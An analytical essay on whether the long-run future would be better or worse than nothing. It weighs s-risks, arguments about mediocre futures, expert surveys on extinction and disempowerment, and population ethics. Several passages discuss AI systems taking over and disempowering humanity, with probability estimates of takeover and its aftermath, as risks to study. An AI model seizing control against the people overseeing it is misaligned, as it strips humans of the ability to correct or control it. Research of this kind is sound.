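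Harm would then come mostly from side effects, while much of the good would be deliberate, and deliberate effort is far more efficient. A mind designed for happiness should produce much more happiness per unit of resources than a mind designed for work produces misery. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1% of resources goes to minds designed for happiness, worth 1 per unit, and 99% goes to mildly miserable minds designed for work, worth −0.005 per unit. The total is 0.01 − 0.00495, or about +0.005, so the good outweighs the harm despite using far fewer resources. If the working minds' lives are four times as bad, the total is about −0.01.

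Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that competition may not weed out benevolent agents. They cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that selection over long periods favours patience, not selfishness, because someone who wants to help the distant future has as much reason to gather resources now as someone who wants to own it.

Extrapolating from the present is less encouraging. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled a future in which humans and animals spread through space and live much as they do today. That future came out positive when they weighted each being by its neuron count, and negative when they used the square root of that count. With the square root, an animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a thousandth as much as a human instead of a millionth, so the many small wild animals, whose lives may be bad on average, dominate the sum.

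Anthis thinks the article missed many of the relevant arguments, and cites a rebuttal by DiGiovanni (2021). Both sides accept that reducing extinction risk probably has positive expected value if happiness is the only good thing and counts about as much as suffering. They disagree about whether this holds on other moral views, and about how far to trust future agents. Any civilisation that survives and spreads has probably acquired a bias in favour of existence, so its members might reflect at length and still accept more suffering than they should. Humans also have a poor record of treating powerless beings well. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent any large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because of the growth of factory farming.

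The two sides also disagree about who would replace us. As in Tomasik's example with the aliens, preventing extinction can reduce suffering even if human expansion would be bad, as long as a replacement is likely enough and would be bad enough. If the chance of a replacement is 25%, its expansion must be more than four times as bad as ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the values we would hold on reflection to overlap more with our descendants' values than with aliens'. This favours survival, but it is weak support for a fourfold difference.

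### Whether suffering is cheaper to make than happiness

The balance also depends on how much happiness or suffering a given amount of resources can produce. Anthis uses "hedonium" for whatever produces the most happiness per joule of energy and "dolorium" for whatever produces the most suffering. People's judgments range from the two being equally strong to dolorium being a hundred times stronger. The comparison depends partly on what minds can be like and partly on the moral question of how much a given experience counts. These are hard to separate because, in Anthis's view, happiness and suffering have no natural unit.

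For designed minds, it seems a reasonable first guess that producing pleasure takes about as many resources as producing equally intense pain. Evolution may have biased animals towards pain, but an engineer could increase either one. Yet when people imagine the most intense pleasure and the most intense pain, and ask how much of one they would accept in exchange for the other, the pain tends to seem larger. This asymmetry may hold for all possible minds or only for human ones.

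The argument that suffering is easier to create than good lives is stronger for anyone who thinks a good life needs many things at once, such as knowledge, friendship and contact with reality as well as pleasure. In 2010, the philosopher Thomas Hurka compared a world of intense, mindless pleasure with a world of intense physical pain. He judged that the world of pleasure might be good but surely not very good, while the world of pain would be vastly worse than nothing. If he is right, a very bad world, which needs only pain, is easier to make than a very good one. A future that got some of the ingredients of a good life wrong could then contain little that is good and much that is bad. A hedonist, who counts only pleasure and pain, has no such reason to think suffering is easier to create.

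Even if happiness takes more resources to create than an equal amount of suffering, the future could still be good overall if agents devote enough more resources to what we value than to its opposite. In a rough calculation about relieving suffering elsewhere in the universe, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will devote 40 times as much. A sceptic might allow 10 times at most. If all these resources went to minds made for happiness or for suffering, the total would be positive unless happiness took more than 40 times the resources of an equal amount of suffering, or more than 10 times on the sceptic's assumption. If it took 100 times the resources, the total would be negative on both assumptions.

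The resources needed to create suffering, relative to happiness, also limit how bad a future can be. Suppose the best feasible future uses nearly all reachable resources well. If suffering takes as many resources to create as happiness and counts equally, no future can be much worse than −1, because the resources would run out. In the running example, survival-focused work stopped gaining anything when the bad future was worth −1.2. A value that low requires suffering to take fewer resources than happiness or to count for more. To make an otherwise neutral future worth −0.2, a fifth of all resources would have to go into suffering if it took as many resources as happiness, but only 0.2% if it took a hundredth as many.

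### Why MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mediocre futures

Good intentions could keep the future above zero and still leave it far from the best. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a near-best future is a narrow target. Two of their reasons are that a future could leave galaxies unused and that its value may depend on factors that multiply together. Brobin summarises three more. Past societies practised slavery and other great wrongs, and on most moral views ours has its own. Future societies could get new questions wrong, such as how many people to create, what wellbeing consists of and how to treat digital minds. And a future may look close to perfect to us only because we have never experienced anything better.

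People may still hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore ask whether most people will come to know what is good and want to bring it about, and they doubt it. People agree today about health, wealth and freedom because those things are useful for almost any goal. Once technology lets everyone pursue their final goals directly, the outcomes they seek may diverge much further. For example, a world optimised for bliss may look very different from one optimised for satisfied preferences.

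Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might not want to follow their advice. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so alien that few people are moved by them. If there are none, nothing would lead people with different starting points to the same answer, and even two committed utilitarians could disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best.

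Great wealth might make people more generous, since they usually run out of uses for personal luxuries before they run out of good causes. But someone could also keep wanting more galaxies or more shrines to themselves. Billionaires currently give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return.

MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5–10% of the best feasible future, up from less than 1% in *What We Owe the Future*. A future of that value needn't be grim. According to a comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, even our own world without any of its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

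A low score does leave little margin above zero, though. Suppose the mediocre future in the running example, worth 0.05, puts 1% of all resources into carrying out threats. Its value drops to 0.04 if those resources produce as much suffering as they could have produced happiness, and to −0.05 if they produce ten times as much. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* criticises the multiplication model for leaving out such cases. Letting the model's factors go negative wouldn't fix this, because two terrible features would multiply into something good. A better model would add up the bads separately and subtract the total.

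### Trade between value systems

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely way to reach a very good future is for a minority to work out what is good and bargain for it. The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the idea in *Moral Trade* (2015) that people with different values can make deals that leave the world better by everyone's standards. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and were content with the Milky Way, a minority of utilitarians could have the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it hoped for. Trade could also protect digital minds. If treating them decently costs their owners little, a few people who care could pay for it.

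Trade works less well between groups that each want as much of the universe as possible for different purposes. It fails if a few people hold all the power and none of them has good values, or if a majority bans what the minority wants.

The worst problem is that agents who can bargain can also extort. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider what would happen if carrying out threats used a small but meaningful share of resources. If the total good in a future is capped, and goods and bads add up separately, a vast civilisation would probably reach the cap. If bads have an equally large cap, it would probably reach that too, and the total would be zero at best. If bads have no cap, the total would probably be negative. If goods have no cap and bads weigh about as much as goods, threats carried out with a small share of resources would destroy only a small share of the value. Forethought's *Will morally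 motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a shorter version of the essay, warns that unless someone prevents threats, the future could easily lose much of its value or even be worse than nothing.

### Adding up the arguments

Anthis tried to cover the whole dispute by listing six arguments for a positive expected future, six for a negative one, and eleven that could point either way. The six positive arguments roughly correspond to the six negative ones.

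| Reason to expect a positive future | Reason to expect a negative future |
| --- | --- |
| Violence, disease and poverty have declined | Humans have a long record of harming one another and animals |
| People mostly want good things, and technology gives them more control | People also want power, status and novelty, often at others' expense |
| Evolution can favour altruism | Evolution tends to produce more suffering than happiness |
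| Beings who can suffer may be able to protect themselves | Beings who can suffer may be powerless |
| Agents gain from cooperating | Agents can gain from threats |
| If there are moral truths, people may discover them and act on them | People with great wealth can still be very unhappy |

Some evidence, such as factory farming, supports both sides. Farmers don't raise animals in order to make them suffer, which suggests that people mean well, but people could end factory farming and choose not to, so their goodwill seems limited. Anthis therefore warns against counting the same evidence twice.

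Anthis weighted the arguments and combined the weights by different methods. About 30% of the totals were strongly negative, 40% were slightly negative and 30% were slightly positive, with almost none strongly positive. These shares show how much the total depends on the method. They aren't probabilities that the future will be good or bad, and Anthis recommends taking all such estimates "with golf balls of salt".

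When it is this uncertain whether the future would be better than nothing, one reason to keep humanity alive is that better-informed descendants could decide whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this benefit option value, and they think it is small. Descendants good enough to call off a harmful expansion for moral reasons would probably have run a fairly good one anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't call anything off. Their model put the option's value at 0.07, in arbitrary units in which the future's value had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9. Anthis adds that an advanced civilisation would be hard to shut down, especially once its self-copying probes have left for other stars.

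## What experts have said when asked for probabilities

Anthis's totals depend on how one adds them up, so a funder will probably want probabilities from people who know AI well. The running example needs three numbers: the chance of a near-zero future (20%), the chance of a bad future if we avoid that (10%), and the value of the bad future. Researchers have surveyed thousands of people about the long-term effects of AI, but the main surveys have no question about whether the future will be worse than nothing. Most of the questions are about human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

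To see why that isn't enough, suppose three people agree on an 8% chance of a great future worth 0.8, a 64% chance of a mediocre one worth 0.05, and a 28% chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. They disagree only about what happens after such a disaster.

| What the 28% consists of | Expected value of the future | Gain from removing all near-zero risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 points near zero | 0.096 | +0.037 |
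| 20 points near zero, 8 points at −0.2 | 0.08 | +0.02 |
| 20 points near zero, 8 points at −2 | −0.064 | −0.016 |

All three people would answer "28%" in a survey, but by the values in the last row, survival-focused work does harm in the long run.

### Takeover, extinction and an empty universe

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk, asked upcoming attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and they ranged from 5% to 95%.

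Some respondents said that disempowerment might not be bad. One put the probability of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was significantly likely, but added that the future might still have value. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if the preferences people would have on reflection still had a major influence on it. The 25% therefore covers several kinds of future, and respondents didn't all define disempowerment the same way.

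Total extinction may account for very little of the 25%. In an online debate in March 2025, one participant put the chance that all Earth-originating intelligent life dies out this century at around 1%, and another put it at less than 1%, perhaps much less. If they are right, most of the 25% consists of futures in which AI carries on, and the value of those futures could be above zero, close to zero or far below it.

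Human extinction may not be the usual result of an AI takeover. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that, after a takeover, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and that there would be around a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. Another researcher, commenting on the summit survey, put the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35% and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Together, the 35% and 25% figures imply about a 9% chance that AI takes over in the next ten years and human extinction follows. These estimates don't cover what the AI would do with the rest of the universe.

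The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives probabilities from a panel of AI experts that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 1% and 2%. However, civilisation could recover from losing a tenth of its people, and a future full of suffering digital minds could begin without any deaths.

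The same panel made one forecast relevant to lasting tyranny. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Authoritarian states can become democratic again, so this would be only an early step toward permanent cruel rule, and most states that take it may go no further.

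The public warnings of late 2026 also don't say whether the future after takeover or extinction would be better or worse than nothing. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, recounts how Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, warned in September that the race towards self-improving superintelligence risked human extinction. Coxon's posts received more than 170 million views within days, and researchers at Anthropic backed the warning. People in this debate warn about takeover and extinction and attach probabilities to them, but a reader can't tell whether someone who gives a 20% chance of takeover expects a dead universe, a thriving AI civilisation or something much worse than either.

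### "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"

The largest survey had an answer option for terrible outcomes that grouped extinction with everything worse. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part.

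Respondents had to assume that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact "on humanity": extremely good (with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (with human extinction as the example). The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. However, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

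This "extremely bad" option covers both the zero point and most of the range below it. Respondents would choose it whether they expected AI to leave an empty universe or galaxies full of misery. The word "impact" adds to the problem because it can lead respondents to compare the outcome with how humanity would have fared without such machines. Extinction is a terrible loss by that standard, even though it is at zero on Forethought's scale. The phrase "on humanity" also leaves out animals and digital minds, so a respondent who expected humans to live in luxury on the labour of trillions of miserable programs could consistently answer "extremely good".

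Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three further questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the medians were 5% or 10%. These answers were close to the ones for "extremely bad", which suggests that most of the extremely bad outcomes people had in mind were extinction or disempowerment. But disempowerment can be worse than nothing, so we can't infer from this how much probability respondents gave to such futures.

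Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, but only 38% gave that much to "extremely bad". Some respondents may have thought disempowerment wouldn't be extremely bad, or they may have answered inconsistently, as people often do when putting numbers on unfamiliar events.

The survey figures are now mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports average probabilities from the 2022 wave of 24% for an extremely good future, 26% for good, 18% for neutral, 17% for bad and 14% for extremely bad. The average for extremely bad fell to 9% in the 2023 wave, whose results appeared in a journal only in October 2025. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer results in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that those from a 2024 wave "should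 be out soon". AI Impacts' blog lists posts up to 31 October 2025 but none with those results, so the 2023 wave seems to be the latest one published.

Smaller surveys have used similar wording. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 29 forecasters answering *High Level Machine Intelligence negative for humanity* put the chance of an "extremely negative" long-run impact at 59.6%. The question came from a survey of forecasts about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* loosely describes that survey's respondents as junior AI professionals who think AI might have horrible consequences, and reports that three quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. The gap between 59.6% and the 9% average among AI authors probably reflects who answered more than anything they know about the far future.

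*Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* describes another approach, a 2021 survey that its author sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues. The 44 respondents estimated the chance that the future's value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical safety research, or because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. This wording is an improvement because it includes animals and digital minds. But it doesn't distinguish between a common-sense utopia confined to one solar system, an empty universe and a galactic hell, since all three could be drastically worse than the best feasible future. Readers of the survey also disagreed about how large a loss had to be to count as drastic, with suggestions ranging from 10% to 50% of the future's value.

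### Questions that did ask for a sign

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, came closest to asking whether a large part of the future will be good or bad. Early in 2025 they surveyed 67 people, including 18 who study digital minds, 18 who work on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics.

In one question, respondents rated the combined welfare they expected for all digital minds in existence ten years after the first one, from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). They had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to count only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. Among the 52 who answered, the median was 5 and the mean 4.4, and 20% expected welfare to be negative overall.

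The 20% is the share of experts, about ten people, who expected digital minds to be miserable on balance, not the probability of that outcome. Caviola and Saad asked for the balance "in expectation", so each person had to average over the possibilities. If all 52 had seen a 30% chance of terrible suffering and a 70% chance of great happiness, they could all have answered 5, and the share expecting a negative balance would have been 0%. If they had all been nearly certain of mild discomfort instead, they could all have answered 3, and the share would have been 100%, even though they would be far less worried about s-risks than in the first case.

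The ten-year limit also leaves out nearly all of a future that might last billions of years. Digital minds' lives could matter a great deal even in that decade, since the median respondent expected them to match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. But companies might treat the first digital minds badly and then improve under public pressure, or treat them well until competition intensified. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds likely or important. It is hard to tell which way this would push the answers on welfare, since people may enter the field because they fear suffering or because they hope for very happy minds.

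In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, as did 69.8% of "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) and 42.0% of the public. As with the AI Impacts question, "positive" here presumably means better than without AI. Even if AI made the United States worse, nearly everyone there could still be glad to be alive, and the value of that future would be well above zero.

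### Votes about priorities

Two groups have voted directly on priorities. In one vote, the organisers of the February 2026 summit asked whether the community working on existential risk should put more or less into various problems, "on the current margin", and scored the answers from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. "Better futures" work scored +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14, mostly because of respondents who expected AI capable of nearly all jobs to arrive after 2032.

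Respondents could have given preventing takeover a negative score and still thought it important. One critic noted that some people may have voted for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and had to take from one problem to give to another. The scores also don't show how many respondents were thinking about futures worse than nothing. A person could want more work on human takeover because a dictator might waste most of the universe or because one might fill it with prisoners, and "better futures" covers both upside and downside work.

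The same critic objected that the organisers had mostly invited people who leaned heavily towards one cluster of beliefs, which the critic estimated makes up perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Attendees also received widely read memos that urged more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers then presented the poll as the opinion of leaders in the field. An organiser replied that attendees' own votes soon decided which memos got the most prominence, and that many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading them. This makes it less likely that the memos caused the high score, but it doesn't address the choice of invitees. Groups that campaign for a pause in AI development, for instance, might have answered very differently.

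The other vote took place in March 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, asked users how far they agreed that reducing the chance of "our extinction" was better, on the margin, than increasing the value of futures where we survive. A footnote defined "our" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life. In *Existential Choices Debate Week*, MacAskill predicted that few people who properly understood the statement would agree with it, because under this definition most AI safety work improves futures where we survive.

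Some voters didn't use the definition, so two people with much the same worry about AI could vote on opposite sides. William Kiely noticed that an AI takeover that killed every human wouldn't count as extinction under the footnote's definition, so he ignored it and agreed fairly strongly with the statement. Owen Cotton-Barratt followed the footnote and disagreed, even though he thought existential risk from AI deserved the most attention.

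Tremlett accepted that the wording was becoming a problem and suggested counting a takeover by a morally worthless AI as extinction. Cotton-Barratt replied that people who disagreed about values would then disagree about what counted as extinction, for example if some small component of the AI had a little moral value. The wrap-up post, *Best of*, shows the final vote as a picture and gives no totals in the text. Exact totals would have been hard to use because voters were answering at least two different questions.

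### What individuals have said

Individual judgements about net-negative futures are easy to find, but few include a probability. In the same forum discussion, John Salter wrote that the far future seemed net negative on average on our current trajectory, so reducing extinction risk would only multiply the harm. Another participant thought the future's value was positive, "but not robustly so". David Mathers had no idea whether to agree with the debate statement. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the 2021 rebuttal that Anthis cites, called this the most honest answer from an impartial point of view. One commenter guessed that unhappy digital minds were at least half as likely as generally happy ones, which implies a probability of at least one in three if those are the only two possibilities.

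Specialists in s-risks have mostly avoided numbers too. Daniel argued in 2017 that s-risks were not much less likely than human extinction from AI, which implies a number only for someone who already has an estimate for extinction. Other people consider them much less likely than either extinction or successful alignment. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-negligible* argues that the probability is too high to ignore, partly because vast suffering could come about in many separate ways. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would add up to a chance of nearly 10%, but ten with a chance of one in 100,000 each would add up to only about one in 10,000. The routes also may not be independent, since a civilisation that protected digital minds might close several of them at once. The argument shows that an overall estimate should be higher than the estimate for any single route, but it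 doesn't provide estimates for the individual routes.

So no survey supports the 10% chance given to the bad future in the running example, and these judgements would fit 1% or 30% about as well. How much that matters depends on how bad the bad future is. Suppose we keep the great future at 10% given survival and adjust the chance of the mediocre one to make up the difference. If the bad future is worth −0.2, *F* is about 0.12 when its chance is 1% and 0.05 when its chance is 30%, so survival is worth having either way. If the bad future is worth −2, *F* is about 0.10 at 1% and −0.49 at 30%.

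### How much the wording matters

People's probability estimates for very unlikely or unfamiliar events can depend heavily on the answer format. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. Those who gave it as "1 in X" had a median of about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Estimates of s-risks should be at least as sensitive to format, because far fewer people have thought about them.

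The AI Impacts survey contains a milder example. Of the respondents who gave a probability that AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, 47% put it at 10% or higher. A separate group considered only cases where this happened because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and 51% of them put the probability at 10% or higher. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The difference is small, but it suggests that a more vivid description can raise an estimate even when the event it describes is narrower.

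Critics have also objected that AI Impacts' choice of questions encourages worry. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers this objection and places the survey within the effective altruism movement. Critics argue that the movement's growing focus on speculative dangers distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. However, Grace and colleagues drew their respondents from the author lists of six publication venues and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That makes the sample much better defined than a summit's guest list, but it doesn't show that AI researchers can judge well how happy a civilisation will be in a million years.

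Careless reporting can add another error. The average expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted that 23% of the panel would judge AI progress by 2030 to have been rapid. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report after critics pointed out the difference. The 20% in Caviola and Saad's survey could easily be misreported in the same way.

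### A question that would separate zero from below zero

A better survey would define the zero point in words, count every being that can fare well or badly, and give no examples that suggest an answer. Half of the respondents could answer in percentages and half in odds, to show how much the format affects the answers. Each person could also answer twice, once by their own values and once on the assumption that equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out. Comparing the two sets of answers would show how much of any disagreement is about what will happen and how much is about ethics.

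With the values used so far, someone who believed the running example would answer the first question below with 8%, 64%, 20%, 0% and 8%. The second question measures how bad the bad futures are: an answer of about 17% means their average value is −0.2, and an answer of about 67% means it is −2. The third question measures how much preventing a takeover would help.

> (1) Suppose that all intelligent life from Earth, including AI, painlessly ceased to exist tomorrow and that nothing ever replaced it. Call the value of that outcome zero. Counting everything that will happen from tomorrow on to all humans, animals and digital minds, how likely is it that the actual future will be (a) at least a tenth as good as the best future we could realistically reach; (b) between a thousandth and a tenth as good; (c) better or worse than zero by less than a thousandth of the best future's value; (d) worse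 than zero by between a thousandth and a tenth of that value; or (e) worse than zero by more than a tenth of that value? Your answers should add up to 100%. (2) Imagine a gamble that leads either to the best future or to one drawn at random from (d) and (e), in proportion to their likelihood. What chance of the best future would make the gamble exactly as good as zero? (3) For each of (a) to (e), how much of the probability comes from futures that AI systems control against the wishes of humans?

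## How much suffering should count against happiness

Two people could agree about what will happen and still disagree about whether the future is better than nothing, because one may think that a large amount of happiness makes up for some suffering and the other may not. The suffering weight, *w*, is the number of units of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering. Equal amounts cancel out at *w* = 1, but at *w* = 10 it takes ten units of happiness to offset one unit of suffering.

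In the running example, *w* multiplies the bad future's value of −0.2 and leaves the other futures alone, so

*F* = (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.05) − (0.1 × 0.2 × *w*) = 0.12 − 0.02*w*

Removing all near-zero risk then gains 0.024 − 0.004*w*. Halving the chance of the bad future gains 0.002 + 0.008*w*, and moving 5 points from the mediocre future to the great one gains 0.03 whatever *w* is. Downside work therefore gains more than survival-focused work when *w* is above about 1.8, and more than upside work when *w* is above 3.5. At *w* = 6, *F* is zero, and above that survival-focused work lowers expected value in the long run.

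These thresholds depend on forecasts as well as ethics. *F* reaches zero when *w* equals the expected good divided by the expected bad, which here is 0.12 / 0.02, or 6. If the bad future's chance is 1% instead of 10%, and the mediocre future's chance rises to offset the change, this break-even weight rises to about 62. If the bad future's chance is 30%, with the same kind of offset, the weight falls to about 1.8. The example assumes that the mediocre future contains no suffering. If its value of 0.05 is instead 0.06 of good minus 0.01 of bad, the break-even weight falls from 6 to about 4.6.

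A downside-focused view puts preventing very bad futures ahead of creating very good ones, and an upside-focused view does the reverse. Which view a person holds depends partly on their forecasts. In the running example, someone who counts suffering three times as much as happiness would still put upside work first, but would switch to downside work if the bad future were twice as likely. One advocate of suffering-focused ethics guesses that a view becomes downside-focused only if it counts extreme suffering about 100 times as much as the best possible happiness, or perhaps 1,000 times. These figures are far above 3.5 because the advocate expects the future to contain much more happiness than suffering.

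### Equal weights

Symmetric total utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing and sets *w* at 1. Its main attraction is that a benefit counts equally whoever receives it and whenever they live. It also gives every outcome a number, so it can handle uncertainty by averaging, which is hard to do under many rival theories.

The usual complaint about the total view is that it justifies sacrificing almost anything for a large enough population. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, imagines a good future with 10^20 flourishing people. On the total view, replacing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction with a one-in-a-billion chance of that future would be worth more than ten times the wellbeing of everyone now alive. MacAskill raised a related problem in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online discussion hosted by Tremlett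 (2025). He imagines a choice between the common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size. The gamble has twice the expected total, so a total utilitarian should take it, which MacAskill finds hard to accept.

Defenders can reply that every alternative has implications at least as strange. MacAskill agrees that views on which extra happy people add less and less value are "also really problematic", and says he has no positive view he is excited about. This reply makes *w* = 1 a reasonable starting point but gives no reason to be confident in it. The gamble is also an objection to adding up value without limit, so someone could accept the objection and still count happiness and suffering equally.

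### Creating miserable people and creating happy ones

Many people think we have a duty not to create someone who will be miserable, but no duty to create someone who will be happy. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. As Thomas explains the usual argument for it, a person with a terrible life can complain that we created them, but if we don't create a happy person, nobody exists who could complain.

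The asymmetry is closely related to person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On these views, existing can't be better for a happy person than never existing, because if the person never existed, there would be nobody for things to be worse for. Such views avoid requiring people now alive to make huge sacrifices so that more people can exist later.

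Taken literally, the argument from complaints favours extinction. Suppose we can create Eve and Cain, who would each have a wellbeing of 10, and Abel, who would have −1. Only Abel would have a complaint, so we ought to create nobody. Any large population will include someone like Abel. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to have a child who will almost certainly be very happy but has a tiny chance of a slightly bad life.

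Thomas thinks both verdicts are wrong, because some reasons can justify an act without requiring it. The happiness of Eve and Cain can offset the harm to Abel, which makes it permissible to create all three, but it can't make creating them a duty. Knutsson reports another reply, from the philosopher Christopher Meacham, that examples about extinction also evoke feelings about the loss of species, cultures and knowledge, so our dislike of extinction may be weak evidence about whether we have a duty to create happy people.

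If good lives can offset bad ones but never outweigh them, the long-run case for survival in the running example disappears. Letting the future happen is permissible because the expected good exceeds the expected bad, but removing all near-zero risk gains 0 instead of 0.02. Downside work still gains at least 0.008 because it prevents miserable lives. The gain from upside work depends on who benefits.

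That last question arises because almost any large policy changes which people are born. If the great future and the mediocre one contain different people, nobody in the mediocre future is worse off than they would otherwise have been, so on "narrow" versions of the asymmetry we have no duty to bring about the great future. On "wide" versions, replacing one population with a happier one of the same size counts like making the same people happier, so upside work can keep its full gain of 0.03.

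Thomas applies four versions of the asymmetry to a choice much like the one a funder faces. A great future is very likely, but there are equal small chances of extinction and of a drab future, in which lives are barely worth living on average and some are bad. One project would replace the chance of extinction with a great future, and the other would replace the chance of the drab future with a great one. Both require the same sacrifice from people now alive and have equal expected total wellbeing. Two of the versions require improving the drab future, and the other two permit either project. None permits doing nothing, provided that the bad lives in the drab future matter more than the sacrifice.

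This result covers only the people who would be created. Extinction would also kill about eight billion people, so anyone who accepts the asymmetry has a strong reason to prevent it. Lukas Gloor, a researcher on s-risks, similarly argued in Tremlett's discussion that the common-sense utopia looks very good if we ask what existing people want for themselves and their loved ones, since most don't have goals that need whole galaxies.

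The asymmetry also cannot be expressed as a value of *w*, because it can rank outcomes in a circle, which no set of scores can do. For example, there might be three possible outcomes: Adam lives alone at a welfare level of 100; Adam, Eve and Cain all live at 105; or Adam lives at 95 while Eve and Cain live at 125. If we minimise complaints, we should choose the second over the first and the third over the second. But we should also choose the first over the third, because Adam is better off and the other two have no claim to exist. Thomas handles such cases with a method borrowed from elections, where majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

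### Raising the bar for a life worth adding

On critical-level views, adding a new life is an improvement only if that life's wellbeing is above some threshold. The main appeal of these views is that they avoid what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the total view's implication that for any population of ten billion people with excellent lives, some far larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. If barely good lives fall below the threshold, adding more of them makes things worse.

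A critical level affects the running example differently from a suffering weight. If all the futures in which we survive have the same number of people, a critical level lowers the value of each by the same amount. If that amount is 0.06, the mediocre future drops from 0.05 to −0.01 and *F* drops from 0.10 to 0.04. Removing all near-zero risk now gains only 0.008. The gains from downside and upside work stay at 0.01 and 0.03, because the differences between these futures haven't changed. So a critical level weakens the case for survival without giving downside work any advantage over upside work.

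The threshold view's worst implication is that adding a few people in agony can be better than adding a great many mildly happy people who fall below the threshold. One response is to replace the threshold with a range within which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse. A range that starts at zero and has no upper end implies the asymmetry. But as Thomas points out, it also implies that we never have a duty to create extra people, even if they would be extremely happy and everyone else would benefit enormously.

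### Giving suffering extra weight

Negative-leaning views accept that happiness can make up for suffering but set *w* above 1. The argument for them is that someone in agony needs help urgently, while creating a new happy person doesn't seem urgent in the same way. People also tend to imagine the worst pains as stronger than the best pleasures, which gives these views some support.

That tendency may reflect human biology rather than ethics. An animal that could make itself blissful at will would stop looking for food, so natural selection strongly favored keeping bliss rare and short. There was less selection pressure against animals being able to put themselves in agony, since they avoid it anyway. Defenders of negative-leaning views answer that urgency depends on more than intensity, because the absence of even the greatest bliss isn't a problem for anyone who doesn't exist. That is a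 good answer for someone who already accepts something like the procreation asymmetry, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a missed chance of bliss is a real loss.

The extra weight is also easy to count twice. Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, separates two questions: whether equal amounts of good and bad contribute equally to how well a person's life goes, and whether equal amounts of wellbeing and ill-being count equally in morality. Someone could say the bad counts three times as much in the first case and twice as much in the second, which would give *w* = 6. But someone who chose −0.2 for the bad future by asking what gamble they would accept has probably already included some of that weight. The formula works only if −0.2 is the bad future's value when equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out.

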